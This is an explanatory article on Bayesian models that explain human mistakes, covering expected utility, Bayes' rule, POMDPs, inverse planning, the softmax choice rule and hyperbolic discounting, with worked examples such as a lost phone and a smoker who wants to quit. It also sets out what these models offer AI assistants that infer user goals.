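# Explaining human mistakes with Bayesian models of uncertainty, and what this offers AI assistants

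## Optimal choice, uncertainty and inverse planning

People often act against their own goals. They look for things in the wrong places, abandon plans too early and misjudge odds they could work out with simple arithmetic. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have developed theories that explain much of this behaviour as reasonable inference and planning by a mind with false beliefs, noisy estimates and little time. These theories are Bayesian because they represent a person's beliefs as probabilities and use Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change probabilities, to model how those beliefs change. The same mathematics is relevant to designers of AI assistants. An assistant has to infer what its user wants mostly from what the user does, and it will help with the wrong thing if it takes a mistake for a preference.

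A woman looks for her phone in the kitchen, then in her coat, then in the bedroom. It is in her car, where her flatmate saw it an hour ago. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) uses a similar scene to introduce a model of users with fading memories. To help her, the flatmate must work out what she is looking for, where she thinks it is, and perhaps why she thinks so. Saying "It's in the car" helps if she has forgotten where she left her phone, but not if she is looking for her glasses, and if she is only tidying up, she doesn't need help.

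### Choosing well under uncertainty

Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, its expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability:

expected utility of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50% chance that the phone is in the kitchen, 30% in the coat, 15% in the bedroom and 5% in the car. Finding it adds 10 to her utility, checking any one place subtracts 1, and a quick look has an 80% chance of finding the phone if it is there. Checking the kitchen then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 3. Checking the car has an expected utility of 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 − 1 = −0.6, so given her beliefs, it isn't worth checking.

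The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out the standard argument for averaging over possible outcomes rather than preparing for the worst, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Suppose a person can rank any two gambles, her rankings never form a circle, she finds no outcome infinitely better than another, and she does not reverse a ranking when the same third gamble is mixed into both options. Then her preferences maximise expected utility for some set of utilities. Expected utility theory is still the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four standing challenges to it, including aversion to risk and goods that people cannot compare.

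Her beliefs ought to change as she searches. Bayes' rule gives the change:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

The probability before the evidence is the prior and the probability after it is the posterior. She glances round the kitchen and sees no phone. If the phone were there, she would miss it with probability 0.2; if it were elsewhere, she would certainly see nothing. The overall chance of seeing nothing is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, so the posterior for the kitchen is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. The probability for the coat rises from 30% to 50%, making it the best place to look. After she has also searched the coat and the bedroom without finding the phone, the same calculation gives 42% for the kitchen, 25% for the coat, 21% for the car and 12% for the bedroom. She should now go back to the kitchen. This looks absurd to the flatmate, but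 she has reasoned correctly since the search began, and the search went wrong because she gave the car only 5% at the start.

These sums treat each look as a separate bet, whereas most activity unfolds in steps, and a step that gains nothing now may pay later. The usual description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states (the ways things can stand), a set of actions, a transition probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a) for each step, and a discount factor, here γ, that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. The value of a state is the discounted total that the best plan can expect from there on. It satisfies Bellman's equation:

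V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a location is the reward for the best next step plus the discounted value of where that step leads. If the phone is within reach, picking it up yields 10 − 1 = 9. One room further away, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 for the walk, the value is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. Working backwards from the goal gives a value for every room, and the best plan is to take whichever step makes this sum highest.

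An MDP assumes that the person knows which state she is in, and a woman who has lost her phone does not. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and the probability O(o | s) of making observation o in state s. The person now acts on a belief state, meaning the probabilities she assigns to the ways the world might be. After each action and observation she revises it:

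new b(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one computes the right-hand side for every state and then scales the results to add up to 1. The sum adjusts the old belief for whatever the action may have changed, and the factor in front reweights each state by how likely she would be to see what she just saw if that state were the true one. Her lost phone stays where it is, so the sum leaves her old belief unchanged and the update is the same one she made in the kitchen. In a POMDP, looking also has value even when it changes nothing in the world, because it can improve every later choice.

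### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

The woman reasons about the world from the evidence of an empty kitchen, while her flatmate reasons about the woman from where she walks. Both can use Bayes' rule, so the two inferences are easy to confuse, but the flatmate can know exactly where the phone is and still be quite unsure where the woman thinks it is.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave the flatmate's problem its name and a mathematical form. Planning runs from goals to actions. Inverse planning runs the other way, asking which goals would have made the observed actions likely. With beliefs and mental limits added to the unknowns, the rule is:

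P(goal, beliefs, limits | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, beliefs, limits) × P(goal, beliefs, limits)

Most of the computation goes into the likelihood, the first factor on the right. The observer has to solve the planning problem from the other person's point of view, once for every combination under consideration. A perfect planner would nearly always have one best action, so a single odd step would permanently rule out a goal. Most models therefore use a softmax choice rule, under which better actions are more likely but not certain.

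Suppose the flatmate thinks there is a 70% chance that the woman wants her phone and a 30% chance that she wants her glasses, which are on the kitchen counter. If she wants the phone, the flatmate thinks there is a 60% chance that she has forgotten the car. She walks to the kitchen.

| What she wants and believes | Prior | Chance of going to the kitchen | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
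| Phone; has forgotten the car | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.378 | 57% |
| Phone; remembers the car | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 2% |
| Glasses | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 41% |

The phone is the likelier goal, at 59%. An observer who assumed that people know where their things are would leave out the first row, put the whole 0.70 in the second, and arrive at 11% for the phone. That observer would hand her the glasses, despite seeing the same walk and starting with the same opinion about her goals. Suppose she then leaves the kitchen for the coat without picking the glasses up. If the chance of that is 0.8 for someone who has forgotten the car and 0.05 under each of the other two readings, the probability of the first row rises to 96%.

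The flatmate could represent mental limits by adding rows, for example by splitting the first row between a woman with a poor memory and one who was merely distracted last night. Both would be equally likely to walk to the kitchen, so this walk can't distinguish them, but seeing how often she loses her phone over a month might. Researchers have begun to choose situations that make such limits easier to infer. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats choosing an environment as designing an experiment, and picks the environment that should reveal most about a planner's mental limits.

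Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people reason about each other this way. They showed participants animated figures moving through mazes and asked which of three marked goals each figure was after. When a figure walked round a solid wall, participants could not tell whether it was heading for the upper or the lower goal. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to the lower goal, the same detour made them doubt that goal, as inverse planning predicts. The predictions of a model in which goals can change along the way correlated with participants' judgements at 0.97. However, a crude rule based only on the figure's latest movement reached 0.96, and the two differed mainly on a small set of trials in which the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path was not.

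*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs to inverse planning. In its main example, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck, looks round the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck and turns back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and wrongly expected to find a Mexican truck there, although no such truck appears in the scene. Across 73 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with participants' ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version that could not represent false beliefs, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. A set of fitted motion cues did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but much worse on desires (0.62).

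These experiments show that human observers interpret behaviour roughly as inverse planning prescribes. They cannot show that the interpretations are correct, because the experimenters designed the paths and no real student chose them. Baker and colleagues also excluded from the analysis five of the original 78 scenarios because they did not fit the assumption of a rational agent. That restriction is fair for predicting how observers explain sensible behaviour, but an account of mistakes has to include such cases.

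Machine learning has its own form of the idea, called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect reward, but somebody has to specify the reward, which is hard for a task like clearing a table. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* posed the reverse problem of inferring a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe how economists had been doing much the same since the 1980s, under the name of dynamic discrete choice, to predict how people would respond to untried policies. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off time, distance, hills and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

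Ng and Russell's problem is defined in terms of optimal behaviour. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) contrasts inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which the behaviour is approximately optimal, with Bayesian inverse planning, which treats the behaviour as the output of a planner that may itself have limits. With either approach, many explanations can fit the same actions. In the extreme case, a reward function that gives the same reward for everything makes every action optimal, so it explains any behaviour.

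### Three standards for calling an action a mistake

The trip to the kitchen was a mistake if we judge it against the true state of the world, since the phone was in the car. This standard is simple to apply for anyone who knows the facts, but it is harsh because it counts bad luck as error. Zhu and colleagues use a milder standard, comparing the person's action with the best action for someone who had seen the same things and remembered them perfectly.

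Going to the kitchen first was optimal given her beliefs, since she thought there was a 50% chance that the phone was there. Starting with the car would have been a mistake by this standard, even though she would probably have found the phone.

The remaining standard is whether she made the best use of limited thinking. She could have reconstructed the previous evening before moving. If that would have raised her chance of a successful first look from 40% to 60%, it would have gained her 2 units of utility on the earlier scale, so it was sensible only if the effort reduced her utility by less than 2. *Modeling Human Behavior Part II* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) describes the formal version, a decision problem whose actions are mental operations. Each operation changes the belief state and subtracts some utility. One action stops the deliberation and yields the expected utility of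 the best available choice. In the 1960s the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory of probability, even if the computing cost more than the prize. He suspected that no theory could account for the effort of thinking without paradox.

An action can fail one of these tests and pass another, and much of the argument over human irrationality depends on which test the speaker has in mind. Bayesian explanations usually take behaviour that fails when judged against the true world and show that it passes when judged against the person's beliefs, or against the best use of the limited thinking she could do.

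### The findings that need explaining

Doubts about perfect rationality predate these models. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed replacing the all-knowing "economic man" with a chooser whose knowledge and computing power real organisms could have, an idea he later called bounded rationality. He argued that some constraints on a decision lie within the person deciding. Someone selling a house, for example, may settle on $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ lines of play, but found that he could consider fewer than 100 by looking only for clearly winning positions. He thought people's shortcuts might well not be the best available, even for minds with their limited capacity, though some later researchers have made stronger claims for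 them.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, then documented errors that looked far from optimal. They gave participants short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of engineers and lawyers. Some participants heard that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times higher in the first case, whatever the sketch contains. The two groups gave essentially the same answers. When the sketch of a man named Dick contained nothing relevant to his profession, participants in both conditions put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, although they used the 70% and 30% correctly when they had no sketch. In another problem, 53 of 95 students thought that a large and a small hospital would record about the same number of days on which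 more than 60% of the babies were boys. The small hospital should record far more, because small samples stray further from one half. Tversky and Kahneman considered the short cuts behind such answers quite useful in general, but the errors were large and systematic, which is difficult to reconcile with any theory in which people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Researchers have tried to explain findings like these in four ways. The simplest account is that people know what they want and how to get it, but their choices vary randomly around the best one. A second attributes mistakes to systematic distortions, such as false beliefs or a pull towards immediate rewards that people will later regret. A third is that the mind's estimates of values and probabilities are noisy, and biases appear when people sensibly correct for the noise. The fourth is that people plan well but only part of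 the way ahead, because planning takes effort. Critics object to all four accounts that a modeller who is free to choose the beliefs, the noise and the effort of planning can make almost any action look reasonable after the fact.

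## The view that mistakes are random noise

If mistakes are random noise, people's choices scatter around the best one, like a good darts player's throws around the bullseye. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls the formula below the most popular model of random choice in work that infers goals from behaviour.

### The softmax choice rule

Under the softmax choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

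P(a) = exp(β × value of a) / Σ_b exp(β × value of b)

The exponential turns every value into a positive weight, and dividing by the sum of the weights makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β controls how strongly value affects choice. The table shows the effect of β on two choices. The first is between two options with utilities 2 and 1. The second is where the woman from the opening example first looks for her phone, using the expected utilities she gave each place (3 for the kitchen, 1.4 for the coat, 0.2 for the bedroom and −0.6 for the car).

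| β | Better of two options | Kitchen | Coat | Bedroom | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 77.5% | 15.7% | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.2% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| infinite | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At β = 0 she ignores the values, and at infinity she never makes a mistake. In between, the rule predicts that small mistakes are common and large ones are rare. At β = 1 she starts with the coat about one time in six, but she starts with the car, which she considers an even worse choice, only one time in fifty.

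From someone's choices, we can infer only the product of β and the difference in utility, so a person who cares a lot but chooses carelessly can behave exactly like one who cares little but chooses carefully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore notes that estimating β requires some choices for which the true reward is already known.

### Where the formula comes from

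One derivation treats thinking as something a person pays for. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, set it out in full. A person starts with a default policy q, the probabilities with which she would take each action without deliberating. Deliberation moves her to new probabilities p, and she picks the p that maximises

Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/κ) Σ p(a) ln[ p(a) / q(a) ]

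The first sum is her expected utility. The second measures how far she has moved from her default, in units of information, and 1/κ is the price of each unit. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the maximisation needs a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for handling such constraints. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero gives

U(a) − (1/κ)( ln[ p(a) / q(a) ] + 1 ) − λ = 0

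which rearranges to ln[ p(a) / q(a) ] = κU(a) − κλ − 1. The last two terms are the same for every action, so they affect only the overall scale, and the result is

p(a) ∝ q(a) exp(κU(a))

If the default policy q gives every action the same probability, q cancels, leaving the softmax choice rule with β = κ. As κ approaches zero, thinking takes more effort than it is worth, and she follows her default policy.

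With options again worth 2 and 1, an even default and κ = 1, choosing at random yields 1.5 with no information penalty. Always choosing the better option yields 2, but the penalty is 0.69, leaving 1.31, which is less than random choice yields. The softmax probabilities, 73% and 27%, yield 1.73 with a penalty of 0.11, leaving 1.62, the most she can get. Her wrong choices therefore aren't mistakes by the standard of making the best use of limited thinking.

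That conclusion depends on how the formula measures the effort of thinking. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derived this measure from three axioms. The effort of narrowing down a set of possibilities should depend only on probabilities, add up over successive steps, and be greater the less probable the result. Only a multiple of the negative logarithm of the probability satisfies all three. They motivated the axioms with physics, where the work needed to squeeze a gas molecule into a smaller part of its box follows the same logarithm. The theorem is sound, but it takes experiments to determine whether the effort of human deliberation grows in this way.

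Another derivation, in Jeon, Milli and Dragan's *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), starts from an observer who knows only how far a person falls short of the best reward on average. Among choice probabilities with that average shortfall, the softmax ones have the highest entropy, meaning they add the fewest further assumptions. Each shortfall corresponds to one value of β. In the two-option example, a shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1 and 0.05 to β = 3. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the rule is equivalent to Simon's idea of settling for a good enough option. This seems too strong, because Simon's house-seller follows a definite procedure, taking the first acceptable offer, and the derivation shows only what to assume about him without knowing his procedure.

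The formula is older than either argument. According to *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, the psychologists Louis Thurstone (1927) and Duncan Luce (1959) had treated individual choice as inherently random. McFadden gave the formula an economic basis in 1974, and later recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on their work. In his model, each option has a utility shared by everyone with the same observed characteristics, plus a personal term that the analyst can't see, and each person takes the option with the highest total. If the unseen terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the share of people choosing each option follows the softmax choice rule exactly.

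In McFadden's model, commuters make no mistakes. One who takes the slower bus may like the view, and the choice looks random only because the analyst doesn't know that. People who never err but differ in ways nobody recorded would produce the same fit to the softmax choice rule as people who err at random, so a good fit is not evidence that people err at random.

### What the rule has going for it

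The rule has one parameter and is usually manageable to compute. It doesn't rule out any action, and every choice gives some evidence about preferences. If an observer is deciding whether someone prefers tea to coffee by 1 unit or coffee to tea by 1 unit, seeing them choose tea once multiplies the odds that they prefer tea by e^β, which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 20 at β = 3.

Jeon and colleagues show how widely the last property applies. An observer needs only a list of what the person could have done and a way to translate each option into an outcome. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the choice is evidence that they preferred the robot standing still to what it was about to do. Corrections, spoken instructions and even the state of a room can be interpreted in the same way. Shoes lined up by the door, for example, suggest that somebody wanted them there. A robot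 can therefore combine all these signals in one application of Bayes' rule.

The rule also predicts real behaviour fairly well. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists cases where it has successfully explained bets, attention to advertisements and decisions in the brain. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to routes through a road network, using 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They used a fifth of the usable trips to learn how drivers weigh road types, speeds and turns, and then predicted the rest. The most probable route under their model shared 79% of its distance with the one the driver took, against 72% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. But experienced taxi drivers are close to the best case for assuming that mistakes are random, because they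 know the roads and have little reason to act against their own goals.

### A smoker who wants to quit

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose she smokes on nine days in ten. An observer who applies the softmax choice rule reasons that

exp(β × [U(smoke) − U(abstain)]) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

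and so U(smoke) − U(abstain) = ln 9 / β, or about 2.2 / β. At β = 1 she prefers smoking by 2.2 units, and at β = 3 by 0.73. No positive β reverses the sign, because under this rule people always choose the option they prefer more often than the alternative. The observer therefore gets the mistake the wrong way round: the one day without a cigarette, when she did what she wanted to do, counts as the slip.

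Watching her for longer makes this worse. Suppose she has told the observer she wants to quit, and he initially believes her at odds of 1,000 to 1. He sets β at 1 and compares the hypothesis that smoking is worth 1 unit more to her than abstaining with the hypothesis that it is worth 1 unit less. Each day she smokes multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by e, and each day she abstains divides them by e. If she smokes on nine of the first ten days, the odds shift by a factor of e⁸, or about 2,981, and he now thinks it about 3 to 1 that she prefers to smoke. After ten more such days, his odds are almost 9,000 to 1.

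More data reduces the uncertainty that comes from having seen only a few choices. But the observer's model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. None of his hypotheses describes a woman who regularly does what she would rather not do, so more evidence can only move him towards the least bad of the wrong ones. Theorems on wrong noise models make this tendency precise.

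A defender of the rule could reply that she does prefer smoking and doesn't really want to quit, even if she says she does. This position is consistent, but it denies that she is making a mistake, and an assistant built on it would help her keep smoking. A better reply is that the observer should also look at her other choices. If she buys nicotine patches, the scheme of Jeon and colleagues counts that as evidence that she wants to stop. But the observer then has to explain all her choices with one stable set of utilities plus noise. If she buys one packet of patches a month and smokes on 27 days, the observer has to infer a preference for either smoking or quitting, and treat the choices that conflict with it as noise.

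The information-cost version leaves more room, because its default policy need not be even. With a default, the smoker's odds satisfy

ln 9 = κ[U(smoke) − U(abstain)] + ln[ q(smoke) / q(abstain) ]

If habit alone would have her smoking on 95 days in 100, the last term is 2.94 and the preference term is −0.75. She prefers to abstain, and deliberation has lowered her chance of smoking from 95% to 90%. This is the right answer, but the same record of smoking would fit equally well if she had an even default and liked cigarettes, so the observer would have to learn the strength of her habit from another source. A habit this strong also pushes her consistently in one direction, so the formula still works, but it no longer treats her mistakes as random. Zhu and colleagues use the default in a similar way in their model of someone reviewing an AI assistant's suggestions, in which the default leans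 more towards rejection the larger the proposed change.

### Wrong plans that hang together

People also make mistakes that span many steps, all consistent with each other. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver on a small grid with traffic cones, parked cars and two patches of ice. The car slips sideways on ice with probability 0.4, and the best policy steers around both patches. A driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice makes a series of moves that would all make sense on a road without ice, but that take the car straight over both patches and risk sliding it into a parked car.

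If noise affects each action separately, such a plan is nearly impossible. Suppose a person makes ten choices in a row, each between a right turn worth 2 and a wrong turn worth 1, and takes the wrong one every time. At β = 3, a single wrong turn has a probability of 4.7%, and ten in a row have a probability of about 1 in 17 trillion. Lowering β raises the probability of ten wrong turns to at most 1 in 1,024, at β = 0. But β = 0 describes someone who chooses at random, and this person doesn't appear to. Because the errors are independent, with no common cause, nine wrong turns don't make a tenth more likely. The observer will find it easier to conclude that the person wanted to go that way, just as he concluded that the smoker wanted to smoke.

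Ziebart and colleagues applied the noise to whole routes instead of single turns, because turn-by-turn noise can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose that three equally good routes lead from A to B, and that two of them share their first stretch of road. Turn-by-turn noise gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, whereas noise on whole routes gives each a third. In the taxi data, the change raised the shared distance from 77.3% to 78.8%. It also makes a wrong route a single error, but it doesn't solve the problem of coherent plans, because a route's probability depends only on its total reward. A purposeful drive to the wrong place is no more likely than any one aimless route that loses as much reward. The model also draws each morning's route independently, so it doesn't explain why a driver would go the same wrong way every day.

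### Repairs that keep the noise

The most common repair is to let β vary. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) fitted a separate β to each kind of feedback, because steering a robot well is often harder than saying which of two paths is better. Choices reveal only the product of β and the reward, so they first fitted β using people who had been given a known reward to aim for, then used that β to infer unknown rewards. With simulated people whose errors really were random, the fitted β did about as well as the true one. When those people were very erratic, it did much better than the usual default of β = 1.

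Ghosal and colleagues also proved that it is safer to set β too low than too high. If a person always chooses perfectly, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any β. If she makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. When she picks the option worth 1 over the option worth 2, an observer who assumes β = 1 gives that choice a 27% chance under her true preferences, while one who assumes β = 10 gives it less than 1 in 20,000 and nearly rules them out. At β = 0.1, the smoker's observer would need 100 days to accumulate the evidence he had after ten, but he would reach the same conclusion.

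When the simulated people had systematic biases, fitting β helped if they were short-sighted but not if they were optimistic, meaning that they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. For simulated people who cared about almost nothing beyond the next step, the model matched their behaviour well but could not recover the reward, because every candidate reward fitted about equally well. Results from a study with real people were consistent with the simulations, and fitting helped most when people steered with deliberately slippery controls, but the study had only seven participants.

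*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) also lets β vary, making it depend on the state a person is in, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes it depend on the expected reliability of each judgement used to train a language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes another variant, which assumes that people choose completely at random one time in ten. With two options, no single choice can then shift the odds between two hypotheses by more than a factor of 19. This limits the effect of a single freak error, but repeated errors can still mislead the observer.

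*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) accounts for repeated errors by putting the randomness on policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. A person draws one policy and keeps to it, so an observer who sees an odd habit early on can use Bayes' rule to learn to expect it again within the same episode. This removes the assumption that made coherent wrong plans so improbable. The model performed as well at predicting people's behaviour and supporting collaboration with them as models trained to imitate people from far more data. Those tests measure prediction, and an observer could correctly predict that someone will smoke tomorrow without having learned that they want to quit.

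Economists have mostly worked on a different weakness of the softmax choice rule, which is that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available. In 1960 Gerard Debreu pointed out that this gives wrong predictions when options resemble each other. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes the bus half the time. The bus company paints half its buses red and half blue, and a modeller lists them as separate options of equal value. The rule now gives each of the three options a third, so it predicts that the commuter takes the bus two-thirds of the time, although only the paint has changed. The nested logit model groups similar options, so the commuter first chooses between car and bus and then between colours, which restores the even split. The problem also affects inferring goals, because the observer usually has to guess which options a person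 was choosing between, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to inferring the wrong reward.

The mixed logit model averages the rule over groups of people with different tastes. McFadden and Kenneth Train showed that it can approximate any well-behaved random-utility model as closely as one likes. But in all of these models, a person chooses the option with the highest utility for her at the time. Such a model, fitted to the smoker's record, would describe her as wanting a cigarette on nine days and not wanting one on the tenth, even though she wanted to quit on all ten.

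## The view that errors are systematic: false beliefs and temptation

A smoker can want to quit every day for ten days and still smoke on nine of them if cigarettes become more attractive to her when they are within reach. A driver can head purposefully for the wrong place because she believes it is the right one. Each mistake has a cause that lasts from one action to the next, temptation for the smoker and a false belief for the driver. An observer can include either cause as an unknown in a model of the person and infer it along with her goals.

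Allowing for such causes can greatly change the probabilities. Under random noise at β = 3, ten wrong turns in a row had a probability of about 1 in 17 trillion. If the observer allows a 1% chance that the person consistently mistakes each kind of turn for the other, the probability rises to about 1 in 160, because someone with that false belief would make each wrong turn with a probability of 95% and all ten with a probability of 62%. The observer no longer has to conclude that she chose at random or wanted to go that way.

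### How temptation can reverse a plan

In a standard MDP, each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor γ. A person who discounts like this, and learns nothing new, never changes her mind about whether a larger reward is worth an extra day's wait. Evans and colleagues instead use hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward at delay d by

1 / (1 + kd)

where a higher k means more impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, a wait from today until tomorrow halves a reward's value, but a wait from day 30 to day 31 lowers it by only 3%. Such a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to her now. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, she prefers to wait, since the discounted values are $3.23 and $3.44. When day 30 arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

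The same formula can describe the smoker. Suppose a cigarette gives her 2 units of pleasure today and takes 3.5 units from her tomorrow. With k = 1, smoking now is worth 2 − 3.5/2 = 0.25, so she smokes. Smoking tomorrow is worth 2/2 − 3.5/3 = −0.17, so she plans not to. When tomorrow comes, smoking is worth 0.25 again, so she can intend to quit every evening and still smoke almost every day. A little random noise accounts for the one day in ten when she abstains. The formula describes this pattern but doesn't explain it, and a perfectly patient person whose forecasts get vaguer further into the future could discount in the same way.

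Her behaviour also depends on whether she expects the reversal. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) distinguishes naive people, who don't foresee their own self-control problems, from sophisticated people, who do. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two walks to lunch. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, comes close to a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. This makes little sense whether she prefers the donuts or the cafe, because an identical donut shop was nearer to her starting point. Beth, who has similar tastes but is sophisticated, takes a longer route that keeps her away from the donuts, and eats at the cafe.

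In the model, each restaurant has an immediate utility on arrival and a delayed utility one step later. Suppose a donut gives 10 at once and −4 afterwards, the cafe gives 6 at once and 6 afterwards, and k = 1. At the start, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Steps to arrival | Discounted value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Cafe by the direct route | 12 | 0.89 |
| Cafe by the detour | 14 | 0.78 |
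| Nearer donut shop | 8 | 0.71 |
| Donut shop on the direct route | 10 | 0.58 |

Alice picks the direct route to the cafe because she expects to follow it to the end. But two steps from the donut shop, the donut is worth 2.33 to her and the cafe 2.20, so she goes for the donut. Beth predicts that she would also end up at the donut shop if she took the direct route, which makes that route worth only 0.58 to her, so she takes the detour.

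If the detour were closed, Beth would go straight to the nearer donut shop, since she would end up eating a donut anyway. Alice would at least set off for the cafe. Foresight can therefore make things worse, and O'Donoghue and Rabin work out when it does. Sophistication reduces procrastination over tasks with immediate costs, but it makes people take immediate rewards even sooner. When costs are immediate, a small bias towards the present can severely harm only naive people, and when rewards are immediate, it can severely harm only sophisticated people.

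Naive planning can also explain why people put off a job they consider worthwhile. In another example from Evans and colleagues, someone promises to comment on a friend's paper, due in eight days, but never does. The work is tedious and takes a day, but the friend benefits from each day they have the comments before the deadline. Suppose doing the work has a value of −1 and each later day of help has a value of 0.6. Starting promptly brings six days of help, worth 3.6 in total. With k = 1, putting the work off until tomorrow makes it seem half as bad today, a gain of 0.5, and gives up one day of help that is worth only 0.3 today. The next day, the same comparison again favours waiting. An observer who sees a week of this and assumes optimal planning will infer that the person hardly cares about the friend and acts very erratically. When Evans and colleagues allowed for naive discounting,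 they inferred a higher value for helping, though still a low one.

### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues describe a person by five unknowns:

θ = (p, U, Y, k, β)

Here p is her prior belief about the state of the world, such as which restaurants are open, and U gives her utilities. Y states whether she discounts at all and, if so, whether she is naive or sophisticated. The discount rate is k, and β is the parameter of the softmax choice rule. For someone who knows the state of the world, the expected utility of an action a in state s, considered from a delay of d, is

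EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ]

The last term averages over the states s′ that might come next and the actions a′ she expects to take there. The naive and sophisticated planners differ only in how they predict a′. A naive planner applies the softmax choice rule at delay d + 1, as if her future self would weigh outcomes by their delay from today. A sophisticated planner applies the rule at delay 0, which is how she will really choose when she gets there. If she is unsure about the world, the model also averages over her belief state and updates it by Bayes' rule as she sees more.

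The observer infers θ from the actions by inverse planning. Evans and colleagues gave each unknown a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the continuous ones into a grid, and computed the posterior by going through every combination. The result is a joint posterior, which assigns a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases. A joint posterior is useful because the plausible value of one unknown often depends on another.

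Two explanations of Alice's walk have high posterior probability: her choices are very noisy, or she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe enough to have set off for it instead of going to the nearer donut shop, but not so much that she would have resisted the donut shop she passed on the way. With the numbers used above and no noise, the cafe's total utility has to be between about 9.6 and 27.4, compared with 6 for the donut.

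If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed and the observer doesn't know whether she was aware of this, another possible explanation for her detour is that she wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. The posterior therefore links her belief about the shop to her liking for noodles. If she strongly believed the shop was open, a liking for noodles best explains her walk, but otherwise the walk is equally plausible whatever she thinks of noodles. The posterior also links her discount rate to her liking for the cafe. If she likes the cafe very much, only strong discounting would give her a reason to avoid the direct route.

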